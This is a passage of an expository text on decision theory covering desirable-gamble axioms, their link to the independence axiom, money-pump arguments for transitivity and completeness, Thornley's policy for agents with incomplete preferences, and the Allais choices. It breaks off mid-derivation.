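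The axioms also work as rules of inference. Suppose an agent lists some gambles that it accepts. We can find everything else it is committed to accepting by scaling and adding these gambles and the partial gains. The list is consistent if we never reach zero this way. In the earlier Dutch book, for example, the agent's bets on rain and on no rain add up to (−0.10, −0.10), a loss of 0.10 whether or not it rains. Adding the partial gain (0.10, 0.10) gives zero, so the list is inconsistent. Zaffalon and Miranda compare partial gains to the tautologies of logic, which we can use in any proof without assuming them.

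With two states, each gamble is a point in a plane. Scaling implies that a coherent set containing a point also contains the ray from the origin through that point. Additivity implies that it contains everything between any two of its rays. The set is therefore a convex cone, which in a plane is a wedge with its tip at the origin. It includes all the partial gains but not the tip. It can't be wider than a half-plane, because it would then contain some gamble and its opposite, and hence their sum, zero.

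Now suppose an agent will pay any price below 0.40 for the bet on rain and any price below 0.50 for the bet on no rain, and accepts only the gambles that follow from this. The edges of its wedge point towards (0.60, −0.40) and (−0.50, 0.50), so the wedge is slightly narrower than a half-plane. Buying the bet on rain for 0.45 is the gamble (0.55, −0.45), and selling it for 0.45 is (−0.55, 0.45). Neither gamble is in the wedge, so the agent will neither buy nor sell at that price. The wedge consists of the gambles whose expected value is positive for every probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.50. If an agent's buying and selling limits are equal for every gamble, those limits are de Finetti's fair prices.

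### From preferences between acts to desirable gambles

To compare these axioms with independence, Zaffalon and Miranda start with Anscombe and Aumann's acts, which assign a lottery over finitely many outcomes to each state. In this section p, q, r and s are acts. The agent's strict preferences satisfy three conditions:

- No act is better than itself, and preferences are transitive.
- Independence: p ≻ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r, for every r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1.
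- There is a worst outcome z, such that every other act is strictly better than getting z in every state.

The list contains neither completeness nor continuity.

For each state and outcome, the difference p − q is the chance of that outcome under p minus its chance under q. Independence implies that the agent's ranking of p and q depends only on this difference. Suppose p − q = r − s. Then p + s = r + q, so ½p + ½s and ½r + ½q are the same act, which we call m. Mixing p and q with s shows that p ≻ q if and only if m ≻ ½q + ½s. Mixing r and s with q shows that r ≻ s if and only if m ≻ ½q + ½s. Hence p ≻ q if and only if r ≻ s. The same argument works with unequal weights when p − q is a positive multiple of r − s.

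Now collect all the positive multiples of differences p − q for which p ≻ q. This collection is closed under scaling by construction. To show that it is closed under addition, suppose p ≻ q and r ≻ s. By independence,

½p + ½r ≻ ½q + ½r ≻ ½q + ½s,

and by transitivity the first act is better than the last. Their difference is half the sum of p − q and r − s, so the sum belongs to the collection. Zero does not, because no act is better than itself. The collection is therefore a convex cone without its tip.

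Finally, we drop z. In each state, the chances in p and in q each add up to 1, so the entries of p − q add up to 0. The entry for z is therefore minus the sum of the others, and we lose no information by deleting it. The remaining entries form a gamble whose rewards are several kinds of ticket, one for each outcome other than z. For example, an entry of 0.2 for Cardiff in the rain means 0.2 more chance of Cardiff if it rains. A partial gain now moves some chance from z to better outcomes and takes none away from them. Such a gamble is a multiple of r − z for some act r. Since z is worst, r ≻ z, so partial gains are desirable and the set is coherent.

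We can reverse every step. Given a coherent set of such gambles, restore the entry for z and let p ≻ q whenever p − q is in the resulting cone. Transitivity follows from additivity, because (p − q) + (q − r) = p − r. Independence follows from scaling, because mixing p and q with the same act r multiplies their difference by α. So the preference relations that satisfy the three conditions correspond one-to-one with the coherent sets. This equivalence is a translation, and it is informative because it follows a simple rule that turns mixing into addition. Zaffalon and Miranda first circulated the result in 2015. Robert Nau proved a similar result for weak preferences.

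### Matching the axioms one by one

Zaffalon and Miranda, in *Desirability foundations of robust rational decision making*, separate the contributions of the axioms. They assume only that the ranking of two acts depends on their difference, and prove that each condition on preferences holds if and only if a particular condition on gambles does:

| Strict preferences between acts | Desirable gambles |
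|---|---|
| Every other act is better than the worst one | Partial gains |
| No act is better than itself | No null gain |
| Transitivity | Additivity, for differences p − q and q − r |
| Independence | Scaling |
| A weak form of continuity | Strict desirability |

The last row needs some explanation, which follows below.

In the same article, Zaffalon and Miranda remove the limit to finitely many outcomes. Lotteries are awkward with infinitely many prizes. For example, no ordinary probability distribution gives every whole number the same chance, and a draw from a continuous range gives each single result probability 0. Zaffalon and Miranda therefore let an act assign any number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a state and a prize, without requiring the numbers to add up to 1. The numbers are proportional to increases in the agent's existing chances of winning the prizes. The act that assigns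 0 everywhere is the worst. This set-up covers any number of states and prizes, and with finitely many prizes it leads to the same desirable gambles as before.

The match does not give independence any new support. To justify additivity, Zaffalon and Miranda follow Walley and suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent receives f or g. If both are desirable, the toss should be desirable too. The toss is worth ½f + ½g in tickets, so scaling makes f + g desirable. This is the usual two-stage argument for independence, and someone who rejects it for lotteries can reject it here for the same reason.

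### One state and three outcomes

With only one state, acts are lotteries. Let the outcomes be a, b and z, for instance Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. After we drop z, a gamble f has two entries, f(a) and f(b), which are the changes in the chances of a and b.

An expected-utility agent with utilities of 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for z finds f desirable if

f(a) + 0.5f(b) > 0.

These gambles form a half-plane. Trading b for an even chance of a or z is the gamble (0.5, −1), which lies on the boundary, so the agent is indifferent to the trade.

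If we change the utility of b to 0.3 or 0.7, the boundary tilts one way or the other. Now let the agent accept a gamble only if it is desirable on both of these utilities. The two half-planes overlap in a wedge whose edges point towards (0.7, −1) and (−0.3, 1). This wedge satisfies all four axioms. Suppose the agent can give up b for some chance of a, with z otherwise. The net gain in expected utility is the chance of a minus the utility of b:

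| Chance of a | Net gain if u(b) = 0.3 | Net gain if u(b) = 0.7 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | b is better |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | unranked |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | unranked |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | the lottery is better |

The agent has a preferential gap between b and the even chance. Like the earlier agent with two utility functions, it violates only completeness. Desirability theory allows the gap but does not settle whether keeping it would be irrational.

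### Completeness and maximality

A coherent set is maximal if, for every gamble f other than zero, either f or −f is desirable. Zaffalon and Miranda equate maximality with complete preferences, but their basic relation is strict preference, so a maximal set leaves no ties between different lotteries. Completeness defined by weak preference is less demanding because it allows ties. The agent with a utility of 0.5 for b has complete preferences in this sense, but its half-plane is not maximal, because it contains neither (0.5, −1) nor (−0.5, 1). Making the set maximal would require adding one half of the boundary line, which breaks every tie in favour of one side.

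Negative transitivity is a closer counterpart of ordinary completeness. It means that if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r. An agent that satisfies this condition can treat every absence of strict preference as indifference without contradicting transitivity. The agent with the wedge cannot, because the lottery with a 0.5 chance of a is not better than b, and b is not better than the lottery with a 0.4 chance of a, but the first lottery is better than the second.

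Zaffalon and Miranda prove that negative transitivity holds if and only if the sum of two undesirable gambles is always undesirable. In the example, (0.5, −1) and (−0.4, 1) are both undesirable, but their sum (0.1, 0) is a partial gain. In a plane, the condition means that the wedge must be a half-plane, which may include one half of its boundary line.

### Continuity and the worst outcome

A coherent set is strictly desirable if every gamble in it, apart from the partial gains, stays desirable when we subtract some small positive number from all its entries. The set then includes only those edges of the cone that consist of partial gains.

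A fair coin gives an example of what this excludes. One agent accepts the gambles whose results for heads and tails add up to more than zero. A second agent accepts these and also any gamble that loses some amount on heads and gains the same amount on tails. Both sets are coherent, and both agents will pay any price below 0.50 for a bet on either side. No probabilities can distinguish the two agents, but only the second accepts the gamble (−1, 1). The second agent's set includes one edge of the cone, so it is not strictly desirable.

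Strict desirability corresponds to a weaker condition than textbook continuity. If p ≻ q, and this preference does not follow merely from z being the worst outcome, then some mixture of p with z must still be better than q. Exempting preferences that do follow from this is necessary to allow an agent with no opinions of its own. Such an agent prefers p to q only when p gives at least as much chance of a and of b, and more of one of them. It therefore prefers an even chance of a or b to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a, a 1/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of z. Mixing any amount of z into the better lottery lowers its chance of a below 1/2, so the preference disappears, which violates textbook continuity. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that the textbook axiom excludes such an agent in every case except one state with two outcomes.

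The translation also depends on a worst outcome. If the worst outcome differs from state to state, we can relabel the outcomes so that it is the same in every state. If there is no worst outcome, we can add one, such as winning nothing, and there is always a smallest extension of the agent's preferences that makes it the worst. But this extension violates even the weak form of continuity unless the agent had no preferences to begin with.

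Suppose, for example, that an agent knows only a and b and prefers a to b. We then add z as the worst outcome. Continuity requires that, for some small chance δ of z, the agent prefer a lottery that otherwise gives a to getting b for certain. The original preference does not settle how large δ may be, because it contains no information about how bad z is. We could choose 0.01, but any smaller positive value would commit the agent to less, so there is no smallest continuous extension. An agent with continuous preferences must therefore have considered the worst outcome when forming some of them.

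Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane used preferences of the same form in 1995. In our notation, their agent prefers one lottery to another if the first has higher expected utility for every utility of b strictly between 0 and 1. The agent prefers a to b, but not when a comes with any risk of z, because the utility of b could be arbitrarily close to 1. They concluded that textbook continuity was the wrong condition for such agents and replaced it with another. Zaffalon and Miranda instead keep the cone, which describes the agent without utilities.

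### Representation by sets of utility functions

The agent with the wedge doesn't have an expected-utility representation, but we can describe its preferences with two utility functions. In his 1962 study of expected utility without completeness, Robert Aumann showed that, under a mild continuity condition, a single utility function agrees with all of an agent's strict preferences. That function may also rank lotteries that the agent leaves unranked, so we can't recover the gaps in the agent's preferences from it. For the wedge, setting the utility of b at 0.4 gives such a function.

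In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a representation that preserves the gaps in the agent's preferences. In it, the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if every utility function in some set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. For finitely many outcomes, the cone gives a short proof. Assume that the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself, that weak preference is transitive and satisfies independence, and that if Xₙ ≽ Yₙ for every n, and these lotteries approach X and Y, then X ≽ Y. The nonnegative multiples of the differences X − Y with X ≽ Y then form a closed convex cone. For any difference outside the cone, some flat boundary through the origin has the cone on one side and that difference strictly on the other. The boundary's coefficients are utilities for the outcomes. They agree with the agent's preferences, because they give every difference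 in the cone a value of at least 0, but they give the excluded difference a negative value. A difference therefore belongs to the cone exactly when every utility function that agrees with the agent's preferences gives it a value of at least 0.

The proof of de Finetti's theorem used a single boundary to find the agent's probabilities. Here, different excluded gambles may require different boundaries, so the result is a set of utility functions. If the agent's preferences are complete and include at least one strict preference, these utility functions are all the same up to a positive affine transformation.

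With several states, each pair of a state and an outcome has a coefficient that combines a probability with a utility. Zaffalon and Miranda scale the coefficients to add up to 1, which makes utilities look like probabilities. In the one-state example, utilities of 1 and 0.5 become 2/3 and 1/3. A strictly desirable set consists of the partial gains and the gambles whose weighted sum is positive for every vector of coefficients in a closed convex set.

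The desirability axioms do not ensure that these weights separate into probabilities and utilities. For the agent with the umbrella and the ice cream, the weights would be 0.6 for an umbrella in the rain, 0.4 for an ice cream in dry weather and 0 for the other two pairs. These weights can belong to a coherent set even though the agent violates Anscombe and Aumann's monotonicity. When preferences are incomplete, some extra condition must replace monotonicity. Zaffalon and Miranda show that the traditional conditions amount to using only weights that are the product of a probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is the same in every state, and they propose weaker conditions.

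An agent's preferences can have gaps even if its probabilities and utilities, taken separately, are exact. Suppose an umbrella in the rain and an ice cream in dry weather each have weight 1/4 + t, and the other two pairs each have weight 1/4 − t. The agent hasn't decided where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Whatever t is, rain has a total weight of 1/2, and so does the umbrella. The agent can therefore put an exact value on any bet on the weather that pays equally in both gifts, and it is indifferent between an umbrella whatever the weather and an ice cream whatever the weather. But it cannot rank "umbrella if it rains, ice cream if not" against the reverse arrangement, because the difference in value is 4t. The agent has left open whether the weather affects what the gifts are worth.

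### Choice functions

*A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018) points out that strict preferences between pairs of options completely determine a set of desirable gambles. Choices from three or more options can carry more information than these pairwise preferences.

Suppose the agent can have Bangkok for certain, an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, or a fair coin toss to decide between these two. Their expected utilities depend on the utility of Bangkok:

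| Option | u(b) = 0.3 | u(b) = 0.5 | u(b) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose an agent rejects an option if no utility function it considers possible makes that option best. An agent that considers only 0.3 and 0.7 possible rejects the coin toss, but one that considers every number from 0.3 to 0.7 possible doesn't, because all three options tie at 0.5. Both agents have the same wedge of desirable gambles, and neither ranks the coin toss against either of the other options when they are compared two at a time.

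A choice function captures this difference by assigning to each finite set of options the subset that the agent does not reject. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) explains rejection in terms of desirability: the agent rejects f from a set if at least one of the gambles g − f, where g is another option in the set, is desirable, even if the agent doesn't know which. In the example, exchanging the coin toss for the even chance is the gamble (0.25, −0.5), and exchanging it for Bangkok is (−0.25, 0.5). An agent that rejects the toss is committed to one of these being desirable, though it can't say which. They can't both be desirable, because they sum to zero. The axioms for coherent choice functions extend the principles of desirability to statements of the form "at least one of these gambles is desirable".

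### Linear tickets and non-linear money

Scaling and additivity are reasonable for tickets but not for money, as the earlier example of an agent with a square-root utility for money showed. An agent whose gambles are in tickets can still have such a utility function. Zaffalon and Miranda compare 1,000 tickets for a $1 prize with one ticket for a $1,000 prize. The gambles are equally good only if the utility of $1,000 is 1,000 times that of $1, which the theory does not require. Utility must be proportional to the number of tickets for each prize, but it can be any function of the prizes.

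In their later article, Zaffalon and Miranda suggest that much of the controversy about independence comes from treating the numbers in an act as final chances of winning. They interpret the numbers as small changes to chances that start at 1/2, so no prize ever becomes certain or impossible. This makes independence easier to accept, but it also weakens the axiom, because many rules that violate independence look like expected utility when the changes are small. One example is the rank-dependent agent from earlier sections, whose rule squares the chances. If it starts with a 10 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 50 per cent chance of Bangkok, it evaluates small changes almost as if Bangkok had a utility of 0.93, with 1 for Cardiff and 0 for Amsterdam. If we swap the two starting chances, that utility becomes 0.74. The agent comes close to satisfying scaling and additivity near either starting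 point, but no single utility for Bangkok fits both. Independence for all lotteries requires the same utility at every starting point, and small changes from one starting point cannot test this.

*Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) drops the assumption that rewards are measured on a linear scale, so it can accommodate Allais's choices, which violate independence. Without scaling and additivity, the desirable gambles need not form a convex cone, and the coherence axioms no longer match independence exactly.

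## Transitivity and completeness: what money pumps establish

An agent with cyclic preferences or a preferential gap has no expected-utility representation, but this alone does not show that anything is wrong with its preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that something is wrong, by describing trades in which the agent would pay for something it could have kept for free.

### The cyclic pump, trade by trade

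Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a version in which a dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than rank.

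She starts with contract A. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She then has A again and is $60 poorer.

One payment would be enough. Write A− for contract A minus a small sum. If the candidate swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A−, she has paid for what she had at the start. The argument that her preferences are irrational makes these assumptions:

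- She trades whenever she prefers what she would get to what she has.
- Her strict preferences have some margin, so that A− is still better than B if the sum is small enough. Otherwise she could escape by refusing to pay for anything.
- She knows all the offers in advance. If the dean knew more than she did, her loss might be due to ignorance.
- Her past choices don't bind her. At each point she considers only what she can still get, a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.
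- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and preferences that would force this in any possible situation are irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter how unlikely she is to meet such a dean.

### Agents that foresee the offers

A candidate who knows the offers in advance has no reason to treat each one as the last. She can use backward induction, predicting her final choice first and then working back to the present. At the third offer she would swap B for A−, so accepting B at the second offer would leave her with A−. Since she prefers C to A, she presumably also prefers C to A−, so she would refuse the second offer and keep C. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer, because she prefers C to A. The simple pump fails because she ends up with C without paying anything.

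The dean can defeat this by asking for the payment first. In Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz's version, the candidate holds A throughout and receives up to three offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | offer 2 |
| 2 | B | offer 3 |
| 3 | C | she keeps A |

At offer 3 she would take C, so offer 2 is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A− and B, so she takes A−. She ends up with A− because she foresees her later choices, although she would have kept A if she had refused all three offers.

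One objection to this use of backward induction is that it relies on what she would do at offers 2 and 3. She reaches those only by refusing offer 1, which the argument concludes is irrational, and it is unclear why she should trust her own judgement after a mistake. Gustafsson answers that she only needs to trust it at points she can reach without a mistake. Suppose she could reach all three offers that way. She would then take C at offer 3 and foresee this at offer 2, so refusing B would be a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. So she can't reach offer 3 without a mistake. Now suppose she could reach offer 2 without one. Refusing B must be a mistake, since it leads to offer 3, so she would accept B. Foreseeing this at offer 1, she would prefer A−, so refusing offer 1 would be a mistake, which again contradicts the supposition. This argument works because every choice that backward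 induction recommends ends the sequence.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed that the agent could instead escape the pump by avoiding any option that may lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list of results. The candidate would never choose A− from A, A−, B and C, so she refuses offer 1. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction still applies to her, and he constructs another pump, using chance events, in which Ahmed's rule does not protect the agent.

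She might also say that "A− when I could have had A" is a different outcome from A−, and worse than B. This would answer the objection to her preferences, but if any difference in circumstances can make an outcome different, no sequence of choices can violate any axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. In an example from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on the alternative, and his preferences among the four outcomes are not cyclic. The pump is an argument only against cycles that remain after we decide what it is rational to care about, and that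 decision has to come from outside the formal theory.

### Acyclicity and transitivity

Each step of the cycle in these pumps is a strict preference, so the pumps support acyclicity, the condition that strict preferences never form a cycle. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs a stronger condition, that weak preference is transitive.

A coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar might be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle of strict preferences. The pump fails if we substitute three lumps for A, one for B and two for C in the table of offers. At offer 3 she may end up with either two lumps or three. Either is at least as good to her as one lump, and three is better, so she refuses offer 2. She also has no reason to pay at offer 1.

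Gustafsson has two ways to turn her preferences into a strict cycle. The first assumes that any small loss breaks a tie. She prefers A to B by enough that she still prefers A after a small loss, so A− ≻ B. Since C ties with A, C ≻ A−, and if the loss to C is small enough, C− ≻ A− too. Since B ties with C, B ≻ C−. This gives the cycle B ≻ C− ≻ A− ≻ B. But the assumption about ties is a special case of transitivity, and someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston may remain so if the trip to Boston costs $1. Gustafsson replies that a tie that survives a small loss behaves like a preferential gap, so his argument for completeness applies to it. This defence of transitivity therefore depends on the money pump for completeness.

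The second way uses gambles on the colour of a ball:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If strict dominance holds and every colour has a positive probability, gamble 1 is better than gamble 2, because she prefers three lumps to one on red and is indifferent between the outcomes on the other two colours. Likewise, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1, so the upfront pump can exploit her. But if the colours are equally likely, the three gambles are the same lottery, and she would have to prefer that lottery to itself. Strict dominance therefore rules out her preferences before anyone offers her a trade, and she can keep them only by rejecting it.

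Neither method assumes completeness. With the upfront pump, they exclude every circle of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference. But transitivity can also fail without such a circle. Suppose someone weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z. They either strictly prefer Z to X, which makes a circle, or have a preferential gap between X and Z. The pumps for circles do not rule out the gap, so Gustafsson uses completeness to exclude it. His argument for transitivity therefore depends on completeness. His argument for independence depends on completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity depends on all three other axioms.

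An agent of the remaining type prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C. It first chooses between A and C. If it chooses C, a trader offers it B in exchange for C plus a penny, and then A in exchange for B plus another penny. An agent without foresight might choose C and end up with A minus two pennies. An agent with foresight anticipates these offers and takes A. It would even pay a penny for A at the start, although it might have chosen C if no further offers had followed. This is odd, because the agent pays to avoid having more options. But the strategy is not dominated, because nothing the agent could have reached is better than A minus a penny.

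### A pump for completeness

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that a common defence of completeness is that "people, in the end, make choices". It also notes that Savage, who found indifference and incompleteness hard to distinguish, worked with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete by definition, because two options cannot each be strictly preferred to the other. But if the agent's preferences have a gap, the relation need not be transitive. In Raz's example, let A be the legal career, A− the same career with a slightly lower salary, and B the career in music. There is a gap between B and each of the others. Then A is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A−, but A is preferred to A−. So anyone who thinks this combination is irrational still has to argue that it is.

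Ruth Chang described a possible pump in 1997. A person is offered A and can either keep it or give it up for a later choice between B and A−, which she likes less than A. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she might give up A. She doesn't prefer B to A− either, so she might then choose A−. Neither step goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with A− when she could have kept A.

Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it. She could just as well keep A, or give it up and choose B. The candidate with cyclic preferences had no such freedom, because at every offer she strictly preferred one of the results she foresaw. The trader also can't rely on the pump, since he may end up just swapping B for A.

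Gustafsson tries to close this loophole by arguing that it is irrational to give up A at all:

1. Giving up A and then choosing A− is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices in it is irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational, because A is out of reach by then and she doesn't prefer B to A−. So the first choice is irrational.
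4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later. So it is irrational to give up A even if she goes on to choose B.

A cautious person who accepts this keeps A and avoids Chang's pump. But her caution exposes her to a longer one. Let A−− be slightly worse than A−, and B− slightly worse than B, with every version of the legal career unranked against every version of the musical one. She holds A and receives up to four offers:

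| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | she keeps A |

At offer 4 she might choose either B− or A. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything better than B, so if she is cautious she accepts B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and she might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't get her anything better than A−. So this pump does force her, if she is cautious, to accept A−, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

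It also requires the gap to remain when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson assumes this symmetry, reasoning that whatever makes two options hard to compare should keep them hard to compare whichever one is worsened. If every small loss would settle the comparison, he treats the options as tied.

The argument for caution is least convincing when the person knows what she would do later. If she always settles such choices in favour of music, giving up A leads to B, which is no worse than A, so she has nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about her predictions, but at step 3 it does assume that nothing would be wrong with her choosing A− after giving up A.

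### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that agents with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option they strictly disprefer to one they have already turned down. In Chang's pump, someone who has turned down A may take B but not A−. In the longer pump, she might refuse offer 1, and must then refuse A−− because it is worse than A−. She then either accepts or refuses B. If she refuses it, she must keep A, because B− is worse than B. She ends with A or B and has lost nothing.

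Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can use backward induction. Suppose it can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z:

1. If the agent goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Otherwise it would have foreseen that going on could only bring something worse, and it would have taken X.
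2. Suppose the policy then makes it act against a preference. The policy must forbid one of the two options, say Y, because X ≻ Y, and leave it with Z even though Y ≻ Z.
3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley says that the proof extends easily to longer sequences. Some plan of this kind must exist whenever an agent can reach finitely many outcomes and its strict preferences contain no cycle, because there is then at least one outcome to which it prefers no other. The agent can pick such an outcome at the start and head for it. At every later choice, it prefers nothing within reach to that outcome, so it never acts against a preference or ends up with something worse than it could have had. If chance events occur along the way, the agent must compare whole plans as lotteries, and the argument then also needs independence.

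This planning agent needs only acyclicity, but an agent that applies Thornley's policy one choice at a time needs transitivity. The earlier agent, which prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, might give up A to get C. If it must then choose between B and C, the policy forbids B, because B is worse than A, so the agent ends up with C even though it prefers B. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity doesn't rule out such an agent, because that argument assumes completeness. So Thornley has to assume that the agent's strict preferences are transitive or require it to plan ahead.

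An agent with transitive strict preferences can follow the policy without knowing the offers in advance, provided it can always keep what it holds. It never holds anything worse than an option it has turned down, so the policy allows it to keep what it has. When a better offer arrives, transitivity ensures that the offer isn't worse than any of those options either, so the policy also allows the trade. The agent needs foresight when it can't keep what it gets. For example, it might give up A for a sealed envelope that turns out to contain a choice between A− and A−−. The policy forbids both, but the loss in this case is due to the agent's ignorance.

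The premise about backward induction leads to the main disagreement. Gustafsson combines backward induction with decision-tree separability, so an option that is out of reach may not affect a later choice. Thornley's policy lets A affect the choice between A− and B after A has gone. Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, on which an agent sticks to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. He grants that if rationality required this, his argument for completeness would fail. But he thinks it does not. Consider someone who planned to keep A and has reached offer 4, a choice between A and B−. Her only reason for not planning on B− from the start was presumably that B was better, and B is no longer available. So nothing seems irrational about taking B− now, and the lost chance of B is a sunk cost. (Other forms of resolve ask agents to act against their preferences, and they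 raise separate problems, which matter more for independence.)

Gustafsson may be right that choosing B− at that point is not irrational, but refusing it is not irrational either, and an agent that always refuses never loses. To show that rationality forbids preferential gaps, Gustafsson needs the losing choice to be permissible, so that he can trace the mistake to an earlier point and finally to the preferences. To show that an agent with gaps need not pursue dominated strategies, Thornley needs only an agent that reliably avoids the losing choice without going against its preferences, and his policy describes one. One can therefore accept Gustafsson's conclusion about rationality and still deny that agents with gaps will lose anything.

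### Swaps and contracts

One reply to Thornley on an online forum was that a trader can swap unranked goods in whichever direction completes a cycle, because an agent with no preference either way won't object. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can safely accept every swap between options it is indifferent between. If it is indifferent between A and B, it prefers B to A−, a slightly worse version of A, so it refuses to swap B for A−. An agent with a gap between A and B may lack that preference, so it has a reason to object to some swaps between unranked options. Accepting them all leads to a loss, but the agent can instead follow Thornley's policy, which doesn't.

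The same critic pointed out that an agent can also pursue a dominated strategy by passing up free gains. John Wentworth's earlier post *Why Subagents?* had suggested thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. If the committee accepts a trade only when no member objects, no series of trades will leave it worse off. But suppose it holds A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A+, which is slightly better than A. If one member prefers A to B, it vetoes the first trade, and the committee keeps A even though every member would have preferred A+.

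Thornley's policy alone does not prevent this, because an agent that keeps A at the first offer has not previously turned down A+. The agent that aims for an outcome to which it prefers no other does avoid it. It ends up with B or A+, neither of which is worse than anything else it could have had.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell revised the committee model by letting the members make contracts. Suppose one of two trades will come up, with equal probability. The first would give one member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. Without a contract, the member who would lose vetoes either trade. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each has an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The committee now accepts trades it would previously have left unranked, as if it were maximising the sum of the two utilities.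 Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them in this way, and that an agent without dominated strategies must be maximising utility.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that its argument covers only one rule for acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports his objection with several theorems and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that incomplete preferences lead agents to play dominated strategies.

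A remaining worry, known as trammelling, is that an agent may avoid losses only by gradually coming to act as if its preferences were complete. Suppose an agent has a gap between a week in Cardiff and a week in Bangkok, even if the Cardiff trip includes a free dinner. This year it can choose Cardiff or Bangkok, and next year Bangkok or Cardiff with the dinner. It doesn't care about the order. If it chooses Cardiff and then Bangkok, it misses the dinner it could have had by visiting Bangkok first and then Cardiff. Thornley's policy, applied to the two years together, therefore lets the agent choose either city this year, but if it chooses Cardiff, it must choose Cardiff again next year, as if it had ranked the two cities all along.

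A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that Petersen's rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start. We can make this exact for an agent that can choose between plans at random and whose gaps come from disagreement among finitely many utility functions, as in the committee. By the separation argument behind Wald's theorem, every undominated plan for a known sequence of choices maximises some weighted sum of those functions. For the committee, accepting both trades is best if the members have equal weight, accepting only the first is best if the first member has more than three quarters of the weight, and refusing both is never best. So an observer who saw the agent carry out a single undominated plan could always describe the agent as maximising expected utility. But the agent's preferences do not fix the weights. It could have chosen another undominated plan at the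 start, and a small improvement to that other plan need not have changed its choice.

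## Independence and continuity: decision trees, the Allais choices and rival theories

Most rivals to expected utility theory keep completeness, transitivity and continuity but give up independence. Many were developed because people often violate independence when choosing among four gambles that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

### The Allais choices

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives the gambles with prizes in dollars:

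| | 1 per cent chance | 10 per cent chance | 89 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because gamble 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3 because the chances of winning are almost the same and gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

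No utility function fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 has

u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1), and so 0.11·u(1) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(5).

If the same person prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3, then

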